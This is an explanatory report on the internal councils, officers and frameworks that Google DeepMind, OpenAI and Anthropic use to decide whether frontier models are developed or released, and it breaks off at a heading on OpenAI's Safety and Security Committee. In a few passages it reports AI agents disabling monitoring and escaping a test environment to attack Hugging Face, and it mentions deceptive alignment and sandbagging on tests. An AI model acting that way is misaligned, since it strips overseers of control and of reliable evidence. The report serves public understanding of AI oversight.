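# The internal bodies that decide whether a frontier AI model is developed further or released, and who sits on them

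## What these bodies decide and how they came about

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) build such models, and each has given an internal group or officer the job of assessing whether a new model may proceed. The companies call these groups councils, advisory groups, committees or forums. In this report, "review body" means any such group or officer.

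The process leading to a review is roughly the same at each company. Researchers train a model, and staff test what it can do, including whether it could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon. Someone then has to decide whether to keep developing the model, whether employees may use it, and whether to release it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this process into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

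### The terms

A development decision is a choice about whether to continue training a model or otherwise advance it. Outsiders mostly notice these decisions when a company decides not to proceed. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first, broad phase of training) of new frontier models by six weeks and said it decided this independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relayed the news site TechCrunch's report.

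A deployment decision is the decision whether to make a model available to users outside the company. Google chose to deploy Gemini 3 and, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), published its reasons for judging the model safe to deploy. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, at least for a time.

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, before or without public release. For example, an engineer might let an unreleased model write and run code on company machines. This matters even without a public launch because the model may already have tools and access to company systems, and few people outside the company know that it is running. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that when California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, he cited the company's disclosure that agents (models that act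 through software with little supervision) in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Each contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the rules require more safeguards. Anthropic (2023) first issued its policy in September 2023. Under the October 2024 version, since replaced, a model crossed one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In a report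 on the OECD's transparency website, it described one set for misuse by people and another for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developers did not intend.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, restricting access to trusted customers, or protecting its weights (the numbers it learned in training) from theft. Anthropic's weapons threshold called for stricter protection against both misuse of the product and theft of the weights, since a thief who runs the model on private machines can escape the product's controls.

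Residual risk is the risk that remains after all this. OpenAI (2023), in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, called it "post-mitigation risk" and set unusually plain rules for it. Staff were to grade a model low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of the kinds just listed, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. They were to do this once without safeguards, using versions tuned for misuse, and once with safeguards. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its grades with safeguards were medium or below, and would develop it further only if they were high or below.

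A model counted as high if, for example, it could find and demonstrate valuable ways into well-defended software without human help. If safeguards brought the grade down to medium, OpenAI could release the model, and the company noted that limiting release to trusted parties might be enough of a safeguard by itself. If the grade stayed at high, OpenAI could keep developing the model but could not release it. If the grade stayed at critical even with safeguards, OpenAI could not release the model and could develop it only to make it safer. The grading is the weak point, because OpenAI itself described its levels and thresholds as speculative, and a safeguard that passes the company's tests may still fail against an attack that nobody tried. OpenAI has since replaced this version too.

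### Assessing, recommending, deciding, overseeing

Accounts of these bodies often use "reviewed" for four different jobs. Assessing means finding out what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Recommending means weighing that evidence and proposing what to do. Deciding means making the binding decision, and overseeing means monitoring that decision, with or without the power to change it.

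OpenAI's 2023 framework gave each job to a different party. A technical group called the Preparedness team ran the evaluations and wrote a monthly report. The Safety Advisory Group judged the strength of the evidence, and its chair forwarded each case to the leadership with draft next steps and reasons. The chief executive or a delegate made the decision. The board of directors received the documents and could reverse the decision or order a different course. The framework also allowed the leadership to decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so the group could not block a decision by withholding its advice.

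The bodies that recur throughout the subject are these:

- **Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC):** Google DeepMind's internal review body of senior leaders.
- **Launch Review forum:** the Google DeepMind body that approves model releases.
- **Responsible AI Council:** a Google body with senior executives on it, which takes up new and high-risk issues.
- **AGI Futures Council:** a Google body that advises on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks.
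- **Safety Advisory Group (SAG):** the internal leaders who recommend safeguards and release decisions to OpenAI's management.
- **Safety and Security Committee (SSC):** the board-level committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions.
- **Responsible Scaling Officer:** the Anthropic executive responsible for carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **Long-Term Benefit Trust:** trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who can appoint part of its board.

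Google DeepMind's arrangement is less clear. According to its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a separate team works with the developers on an Ethics and Safety Assessment, and the RSC draws on it to recommend whether a model should go ahead and under what stipulations. The *Progress Report* of February 2026 says the Launch Review forum approves releases, and its passage on governance forums does not mention the RSC. Two months earlier, however, Google DeepMind (2025) described the RSC as working across teams to monitor emerging risk and review ethics and safety assessments. The RSC may feed its recommendations to the forum, the two may share members, or they may handle different questions. The descriptions are consistent with all three possibilities.

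Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, staff compiled a Capability Report that contained the test findings, the argument that a threshold was still far off, and recommendations on deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then ruled on the findings and made any deployment decisions. If they chose to deploy, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at their own discretion, so the same person could start an assessment and help rule on its result.

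Such overlaps arise for ordinary reasons. Few people understand the tests well enough to judge them, and many of those who do either ran the tests or manage the people who did. Every handover takes time, and a chief executive who will answer for a release has some claim to decide on it. But overlap reduces independence, because someone who has shaped an assessment is poorly placed to find fault with it. Google's AGI Futures Council is a mild case. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, and it advises both.

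A formal separation of roles can also weaken when reporting lines change. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. Some inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and become less able to identify risks in new models, though this is not yet evidence that any assessment has changed.

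### From ethics review to legal duties

The oldest of these bodies, Google DeepMind's RSC, began with a focus on ethics, before anyone had written a capability threshold. Its task was to help uphold the AI Principles that Google introduced in 2018. These listed seven objectives, such as building and testing for safety, and four areas that Google would stay out of, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In October 2023 Google DeepMind said that the RSC had held regular review meetings for more than five years, which puts the first no later than October 2018. The council's remit was still broad in 2024, when *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*, a set of slides by the laboratory's head of product policy (Belias, 2024), described it as evaluating research, projects and collaborations.

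In 2023 the companies began to state in advance what would make them stop, which gave review bodies written thresholds to compare a model with, where earlier they had mainly had principles to interpret. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. In the same month the British government, preparing for a summit on AI safety, asked leading developers for their safety policies, and six of them (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) published answers in October. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes the approach it wanted them to adopt, in which a developer sets out ahead of time which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify, and at what level of dangerous ability it will slow down or pause. Google DeepMind was still exploring a scheme of this kind, in which a model would receive a risk category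 before training and an expert committee could later relax its safeguards. OpenAI followed in December with the Preparedness Framework and its Safety Advisory Group.

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul. On the eve of the summit, Google DeepMind (2024) pointed to its early research on testing models for critical capabilities such as deception. At Seoul, sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks. The next summit, in Paris, brought another round of revision, and Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's updated framework included techniques for handling models that might deceive the people in charge of them.

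Legal duties came next. The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a California statute has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. This would add a formal check during development, well before release. OpenAI still treated a full "safety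 case", like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, goes beyond requesting documents and asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, arguing that they are a public nuisance. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

### What outsiders can see

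The public can read the companies' safety frameworks, their blog posts, and the system cards or model cards they issue as reports on new models. Press reports also cover reorganisations and disputes that the companies did not announce. These sources show the rules and usually the outcome, but they rarely include a review body's minutes, votes, dissenting members' objections, or full membership list. OpenAI's 2023 framework provided for the board to see reports and decisions and for staff to see redacted versions, but it made no equivalent promise to the public.

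Court papers are a newer source. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. No court has yet ruled on these claims. The attorney general also alleges that the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI is not transparent, so the state's own record is incomplete. Litigation may eventually make internal documents public.

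Outside assessors now have more access than the public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would have access to models, source code, monitoring systems and researchers inside OpenAI. Their assignments concern the models and the safeguards, so they may test the evidence a review body relies on without describing how the body used it. They also face limits on what they can publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. thezvi welcomed the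 arrangement but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

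## How a review body reaches a recommendation

By the time a review body considers a model, other staff have usually tested it and written up what they found. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published descriptions of this work, which differ on what the written assessment must contain, how much a model has to change before it needs another assessment, and what reviewers should do when the test results are inconclusive.

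### From a proposed model to the RSC

Google DeepMind (2023) told the British government that its Responsible Development and Innovation team works with researchers across the company to find out whether a model they propose to build or update poses ethical or safety risks. If the model may pose risks, the team and the developers carry out an Ethics and Safety Assessment in a standard format. They record the model's specific risks and benefits, explain how these might arise in practice, and list the safeguards they intend to apply. They revise the assessment at several stages of development.

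For a model that answers questions about photographs, the assessment might record that the model could describe the world to blind users, that it could also make insulting guesses about strangers from their appearance, and that the developers plan to train it not to guess. If testing later showed that the model still guessed in some languages, the developers would add that to the assessment.

A model gets a full assessment only if the team thinks, after an initial screening, that it may pose risks. Google DeepMind did not explain what criteria the team applies, or whether the RSC hears about the models the team clears.

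The company also tests its leading models, choosing tests to suit each one. In 2023 its tests for the language models already in use covered harmful content, fairness and inclusion. It was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons, manipulating people, breaking into computers, or copying itself and operating without human control. The RSC therefore probably had much better evidence then about offensive or biased answers than about the capabilities that later safety frameworks focused on.

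Test results are less useful to a review body if the developers have been training the model to do well on the same tests. Google DeepMind therefore separates two kinds of test, according to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), which draws on work on Gemini, the company's main family of models. Developers regularly run "development evaluations" to track and improve successive versions. Before a decision on public release, the company also runs "assurance evaluations" on critical safety topics, using prompts the developers have not seen.

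Assurance tests address two problems. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, in which case a good score reflects memorization. And developers who aim at a particular score may raise it without making the model safer. Weidinger and colleagues call these tests "arm's-length", though the people who run them still work for the company that wants to release the model.

The RSC reads the assessment and the test results before it recommends whether development or release should go ahead. During the council's review, the developers work with other teams on safeguards.

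The council can also ask for evidence that does not yet exist. Weidinger and colleagues describe how internal reviews of early multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text, showed that researchers lacked good ways to measure discriminatory bias across different combinations of input and output. Researchers then adopted some published tests and built new ones. The council's work occasionally leads to new safeguards. Google DeepMind credited the RSC with spurring the development of tools such as SynthID, which watermarks AI-generated material.

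Weidinger and colleagues argue for testing a model at several points because people understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, but by then it is hard to change. Tests during training leave more room to alter the model, while tests after launch measure actual harm more accurately. A review body that reviewed a model only once would lose one of these advantages.

In 2023 Google DeepMind was also exploring a way to make the first judgement of a model before training it, under the risk-category scheme mentioned earlier. Staff would compare the planned model's expected performance with the performance of models they had already reviewed, allow a margin for error, and assign a category. During training they would check that the model was not performing far better than predicted. The forecast would matter because some categories would require safeguards during training, before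 anyone could test the finished model.

### The release of AlphaFold

The usual tests for a chatbot hardly apply to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Testers can ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions and count how often it refuses, but AlphaFold doesn't hold conversations. The harder question was what someone could do with accurate protein shapes, and answering it takes knowledge of biology and of how people might misuse it.

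Google DeepMind put AlphaFold through what it called a robust process before release. Around the launch of the AlphaFold Database, a public collection of the model's predictions, the company consulted outside experts to understand risks already documented in similar models from other developers. It gave this as an example of how outside advice supports an Ethics and Safety Assessment. It also consults experts about broad social risks that do not suit scored tests.

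The review ended in a public release. By October 2023 more than a million people had used the database, by the company's count, and Google DeepMind was tracking how scientists used the model in later research. The company suggested that the database might save the research world trillions of dollars by reducing the need for slow and expensive experiments. That is a very large estimate from a company describing its own product, but it gives some idea of the benefit the reviewers had to weigh against the risk of misuse.

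In its 2023 description of the consultation, Google DeepMind did not name the experts, report their advice, or explain how its internal reviewers weighed the biological risks. It is unclear whether anyone argued for a more restricted release, or whether the experts changed the release in any way.

### The five steps of the Frontier Safety Framework

The Ethics and Safety Assessment can cover harms of any size, including bias and privacy. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, concerns only the most serious ones. It has five steps:

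1. Risk identification. Staff work out which serious harms a model could contribute to and write specific scenarios for them. They currently cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or undermine human control.
2. Inherent risk assessment. Staff measure what the model could do without safeguards. They use "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around the scenarios, and they give the model extra software and computing power to approximate what people might later build with it.
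3. Risk mitigation. Staff protect the model's weights from theft and add measures against harmful use, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what users do.
4. Residual risk assessment. Staff test the safeguards, for example by trying to get around them, and estimate how much risk remains.
5. Risk acceptance determination. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

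Google DeepMind places an "alert threshold" slightly before each Critical Capability Level, to catch a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches this threshold, staff judge how close it is to the Critical Capability Level, with help from outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan, which is usually mainly safeguards. But if staff conclude that the model is still far from the level and its risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the threshold was too cautious, though it means the people who receive the warning can also decide that it came too early.

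A model that has reached none of the thresholds passes the final step without further argument, because Google DeepMind reasons that such a model lacks the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The second step is therefore very important, since if a test misses an ability, reviewers also have no reason to examine the safeguards.

If a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, staff must also write a safety case, which Google DeepMind defines as an assessable argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, the company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what other public models can already do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release would add little risk. That can be true of a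 single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed them because they let the company start managing a risk before it becomes severe. The writer also thought that the company had not explained the boundary between "significant" and "severe". The lower and higher thresholds for weapons differ in little besides those two words.

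Google DeepMind requires a new frontier model to go through the full capability assessment before its first release outside Google. The exception is a low-risk release, such as giving a small number of trusted testers access, if reviewers judge that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. Requirements for internal use are lighter and depend on the type of risk. If a model has reached a misuse threshold, the company requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. If the concern is automated AI research or loss of human control, it also requires a review before "high-risk" internal uses, such as letting the model build the company's security systems.

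Further development has the lightest requirements. The company must be satisfied that the weights are secure enough, but it can continue training without showing that the safeguards for users or employees are adequate. In 2023, by contrast, Google DeepMind said that recommendations on further development were a normal part of the RSC's work. The council may still make them through the Ethics and Safety Assessment, since the company presents the framework as an addition to its other safety practices.

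Google DeepMind does not mention the RSC in version 3.1. An "appropriate governance function", which the company does not identify, must find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release and review important changes to a safety case afterwards. In a single paragraph on governance, the company says it has clearly allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems. The GovAI writer objected that readers cannot tell who makes which decision, who can block a release, how escalation works, or what happens when teams disagree. The process could work well if employees know the answers, but outsiders cannot check whether the right people followed it.

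### OpenAI's two reports

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's advisory body, the Safety Advisory Group, receives a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges a Safeguards Report on the protections. OpenAI was rewriting this version in August 2026, so the procedure may change.

The Capabilities Report begins with automated tests. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals and add tools of their own. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest a dangerous level of ability. Version 2 has two such levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

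When the SAG receives this report, it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group recommends putting safeguards in place and testing them. If the automated scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. If the group is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might be a study in a biology laboratory, an attempt by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, or an assessment by an outside organisation.

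The Safeguards Report covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, the remaining risk, and any important limits of this information. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

If a model can help a beginner make a known biological weapon, the Safeguards Report might argue that the model refuses such requests, that monitoring catches users who get past the refusals, and that only vetted customers have access. For each claim, OpenAI chooses how to measure the safeguard and what score it should reach. For refusals, the measure might be how much effort expert testers need to get around them.

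This replaced the 2023 framework's before-and-after grading. OpenAI now says that repeating the capability tests on the protected model is flawed. It gave no detailed explanation, but one problem is that a protected model may refuse every question in a standard test and still answer when an attacker rephrases one, so its low score would be weak evidence of how well the protection holds.

The SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the model's ability, the possible harms, the strength of the protections, and the risk that other companies' models already create. It has three options:

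- It can recommend deployment.
- It can ask for more testing of the safeguards.
- It can find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones, or a different kind of release.

OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The list does not include simply advising against release, since even a negative finding comes with a proposal for making some release acceptable. That may be practical when the weakness has a known remedy, but otherwise the group would be under some pressure to suggest one anyway.

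"Sufficiently minimize" is also a loose standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but complains that OpenAI says almost nothing about how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI requires a target for each safeguard but has not published general minimums for those targets, so two groups could follow the same procedure and accept very different levels of risk.

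Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI may take rival models into account. It may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

The SAG depends on others for nearly all of this evidence, and it is unclear whether the team that used to supply it still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The SAG can also ask independent experts outside the company for their opinion of the evidence, though OpenAI does not require it to.

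Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI usually reviews models before release. It also reviews AI agents that only employees use, if they represent a substantial advance in capability. If OpenAI expects that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it selects a suitable version for review before training is complete. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

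The SAG's part in the newer stage-by-stage reviews is less clear. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, without saying how often. The company also wants safety documentation before further reinforcement learning, and said in September that it was working on a framework to turn this practice into rules.

If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for instance because researchers discover that a model is less safe than they believed, OpenAI can ask the SAG to handle the report urgently. The SAG chair should also contact the company's leaders so they can respond immediately. OpenAI sets no deadline for this, and nothing in the provision suggests that it is meant to speed up ordinary launches.

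### Anthropic's reports

OpenAI based its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports partly on those in Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy, and acknowledged the parallel in a footnote to its 2025 framework. Anthropic also divided the evidence between a Capability Report, on what a model could do, and a Safeguards Report, on how well the company had protected the model.

The Capability Report had to contain an argument as well as test findings. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can check the argument for weak assumptions, such as that the tests were hard enough or that attackers would be no more skilled than the staff imagined. With only a table of scores, the reviewer would have to work out what the scores imply.

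At Anthropic, no advisory council reviewed the report before the two executives ruled on it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group forms its own view of the staff's work before the leadership sees it. Anthropic's process was shorter and probably quicker, but fewer people had a formal duty to question the report.

In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic moved to Risk Reports, which cover the overall risk from its models. This is a broader question than whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, because several models might each stay below every threshold and still create a worrying amount of risk together.

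Anthropic has also committed to publishing the reports and to seeking outside review of them under certain conditions. GovAI's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* presents both commitments as examples that Google DeepMind could follow. Publication lets outsiders check the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and an outside reviewer may notice something that everyone inside the company takes for granted. Both benefits depend on how much Anthropic removes from a report before others see it, and on how often the conditions for outside review apply.

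### When a model changes

Companies update their models often, and fully reviewing every small change would take a lot of staff time, so they need a quick way to decide which updates get a full review. If they wrongly skip that review, a dangerous update can reach users without the review body seeing it.

Google DeepMind repeats its full capability assessment if an updated model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if the company also believes that the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To check for such changes, staff examine versions of the model after each round of post-training, when developers refine its behaviour. They look at the model's size, origins and results on general tests of ability, and may add a few of the automated early warning evaluations. They can run the same check on a model that is not at the frontier.

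General tests are quick, but they could miss a model that improves only slightly at mathematics and programming overall while becoming much better at one narrow and dangerous task. The extra early warning evaluations would help catch this, but Google DeepMind says only that it "may" run them.

OpenAI's rules cover changes in how people can use a model as well as changes in the model itself. Its 2025 framework requires a new review if the company lets customers retrain a model, releases its weights or adds a significant feature, and the change means that the existing reports no longer apply. For example, a model that was safe as a chatbot may need a new assessment once it can operate a web browser, even though its weights are the same. Google DeepMind can also revise its assessment after release in response to incidents, but its two conditions for repeating the capability tests concern what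 the model can do.

OpenAI normally exempts smaller models derived from a model already found to be below the High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect they are significantly more capable. If it is unclear whether the rules cover a model, the SAG decides. This gives the group some control over its workload, but only in cases that someone brings to it.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet the new laws in California and Europe. Under this framework, the company also considers every six months whether to update the formal report on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code of practice.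 It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed.

The exception for an upcoming release saves staff from updating a report that will soon be out of date. But people often keep using the older model after the new one appears, and a launch can be delayed.

Anthropic's 2024 policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer order an assessment even when the written rules did not require one, so the officer could respond to concerns the rules had not anticipated. The usefulness of this power depends on how much the officer knows about changes to the models and how willing they are to delay colleagues' work.

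### When the evidence is unclear

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't easily show that it lacks one. The testers may have asked the wrong questions, or someone may later build a tool that gets more out of the model. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests (known as sandbagging), OpenAI says it will find another way to draw out the model's real ability or cautiously estimate how well it could have done.

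OpenAI has sometimes gone further. It says in its 2026 governance document that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under this approach, poor testing leads to stronger safeguards, whereas requiring proof of danger would make review easier for a developer who tested little. However, legitimate users may face restrictions on a harmless model.

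The same document requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, informed by the SAG's recommendation. OpenAI must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, so reviewers know what to watch for after release. For instance, a company might accept a model's hacking ability because only vetted customers can use it, and record that this reasoning would fail if someone stole the weights.

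In 2023 Google DeepMind promised caution in more general terms, writing that it is restrained in developing and deploying models when there is little evidence and high uncertainty. As of 2026, its alert thresholds serve as a buffer, and one Tracked Capability Level uses the same logic as OpenAI, since a model reaches it when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Google DeepMind also concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis and says safeguards should balance safety with innovation. The RSC or another body could use those statements to justify more caution or less.

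More testing would not settle every disagreement. Two reviewers might agree that a model gives a malicious beginner a little help and also helps thousands of researchers, and still disagree about whether to release it. Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2023 that choosing what counts as "safe enough" is a value judgement, and that someone has to make it legitimately. A small group of company leaders would find that difficult, even though they may understand the evidence better than anyone else, because the people who would bear much of the risk did not choose them.

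OpenAI's review of its model Astra is a recent example of how a company handles doubt about the facts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes an initial finding that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running further tests, the company concluded that Astra met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

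The extra tests confirmed the original suspicion. If Astra had failed to find the flaws, OpenAI's reviewers would have had to decide how far to trust that result, since Astra might have found them with better tools or more time.

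## Who sits on these bodies and who chooses them

The public knows more about the members of a review body the further that body is from the daily work on a model. OpenAI has named the members of its board-level Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has named the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The people who read the test results and write the first recommendations are mostly anonymous, which makes it hard to tell whether they know enough to question the evidence or have a personal stake in a launch.

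### Members, chairs and appointments

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a page on the laboratory's website, names two co-chairs of the RSC: Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. The other members are senior leaders from different teams and functions. It is unknown how many there are, which functions always have a seat, or who picks them.

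Ibrahim's job should make it easier to get other departments to do what the council asks. King works more closely with the assessments, but her own staff may have helped write the ones the council reads.

The RSC works closely with an AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory and its chief AGI scientist, leads the council, and its other members are unknown. It is separate from the similarly named AGI Futures Council, the Google body that includes senior managers and Alphabet directors.

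At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints every member of the Safety Advisory Group, including the chair. OpenAI says the group should provide a "diversity of perspectives", but it reserves no seats for particular kinds of expertise and doesn't say who the members are or how many there are. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the choice of chair matters more than any other appointment. The leadership also decides on reappointments, so a member who keeps advising against launches can stay only with the approval of the people who wanted those launches.

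In its governance framework of May 2026, OpenAI lets the Safety Advisory Group propose changes to the framework, and gives the same right to the head of safety systems, the head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. These officers are plausible members of the group, but OpenAI doesn't say whether any of them belongs to it.

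OpenAI has two further bodies with some responsibility for safety. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the European Union, oversee severe risks for the purposes of European law. The other body is the Mission Advisory Council, whose membership is unknown. Three dismissed employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the council and the two better-known bodies, and wrote that all three bodies held "oversight responsibility for safety".

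Anthropic gives the main internal role to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 it announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the role from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's members are outsiders. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who were to elect their own successors, so the company's influence over the membership should fade as the original trustees leave.

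Four other developers published frameworks in 2025 that identify the people responsible by job or rank:

- Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates.
- Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* refers only to senior decision-makers.
- Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, staff report a model that crosses a threshold to the senior vice president whose team developed it, the chief security officer and legal counsel.
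- xAI's *Risk Management Framework* provides for "risk owners", individuals who each answer for particular risks.

Amazon's list is the most specific, and it includes the executive with the most obvious interest in releasing the model. The security officer and the lawyers may balance that interest, but only if they are willing to disagree with a senior colleague about his or her own product.

The table gives the last known membership of each body. Some entries are old, and a company may have changed its arrangements without announcing it.

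| Body | Chair or officer | Members and size | Who appoints them | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Senior leaders from across teams and functions; number unknown | Unknown | None known |
| AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | Shane Legg | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI Futures Council (Google) | Unknown | Google senior managers and Alphabet directors; number unknown | Unknown | Possibly, through Alphabet's board |
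| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | Unknown | Internal leaders; names and number unknown | Chief executive or a delegate | None known as members |
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Zico Kolter | Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman (named in 2024); Paul Christiano (from September 2026) | Probably the OpenAI Foundation's board | All, as far as known |
| Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | Jared Kaplan (announced October 2024) | One person | Unknown | No |
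| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Neil Buddy Shah (last known) | Five trustees at first; current number unconfirmed | The sitting trustees | All |
| Microsoft | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Meta | Unknown | Senior decision-makers; number unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Amazon | Unknown | Senior vice president for the model team, chief security officer, legal counsel | Members hold their places through their jobs | None known |
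| xAI | Individual risk owners | Unknown | Unknown | None known |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

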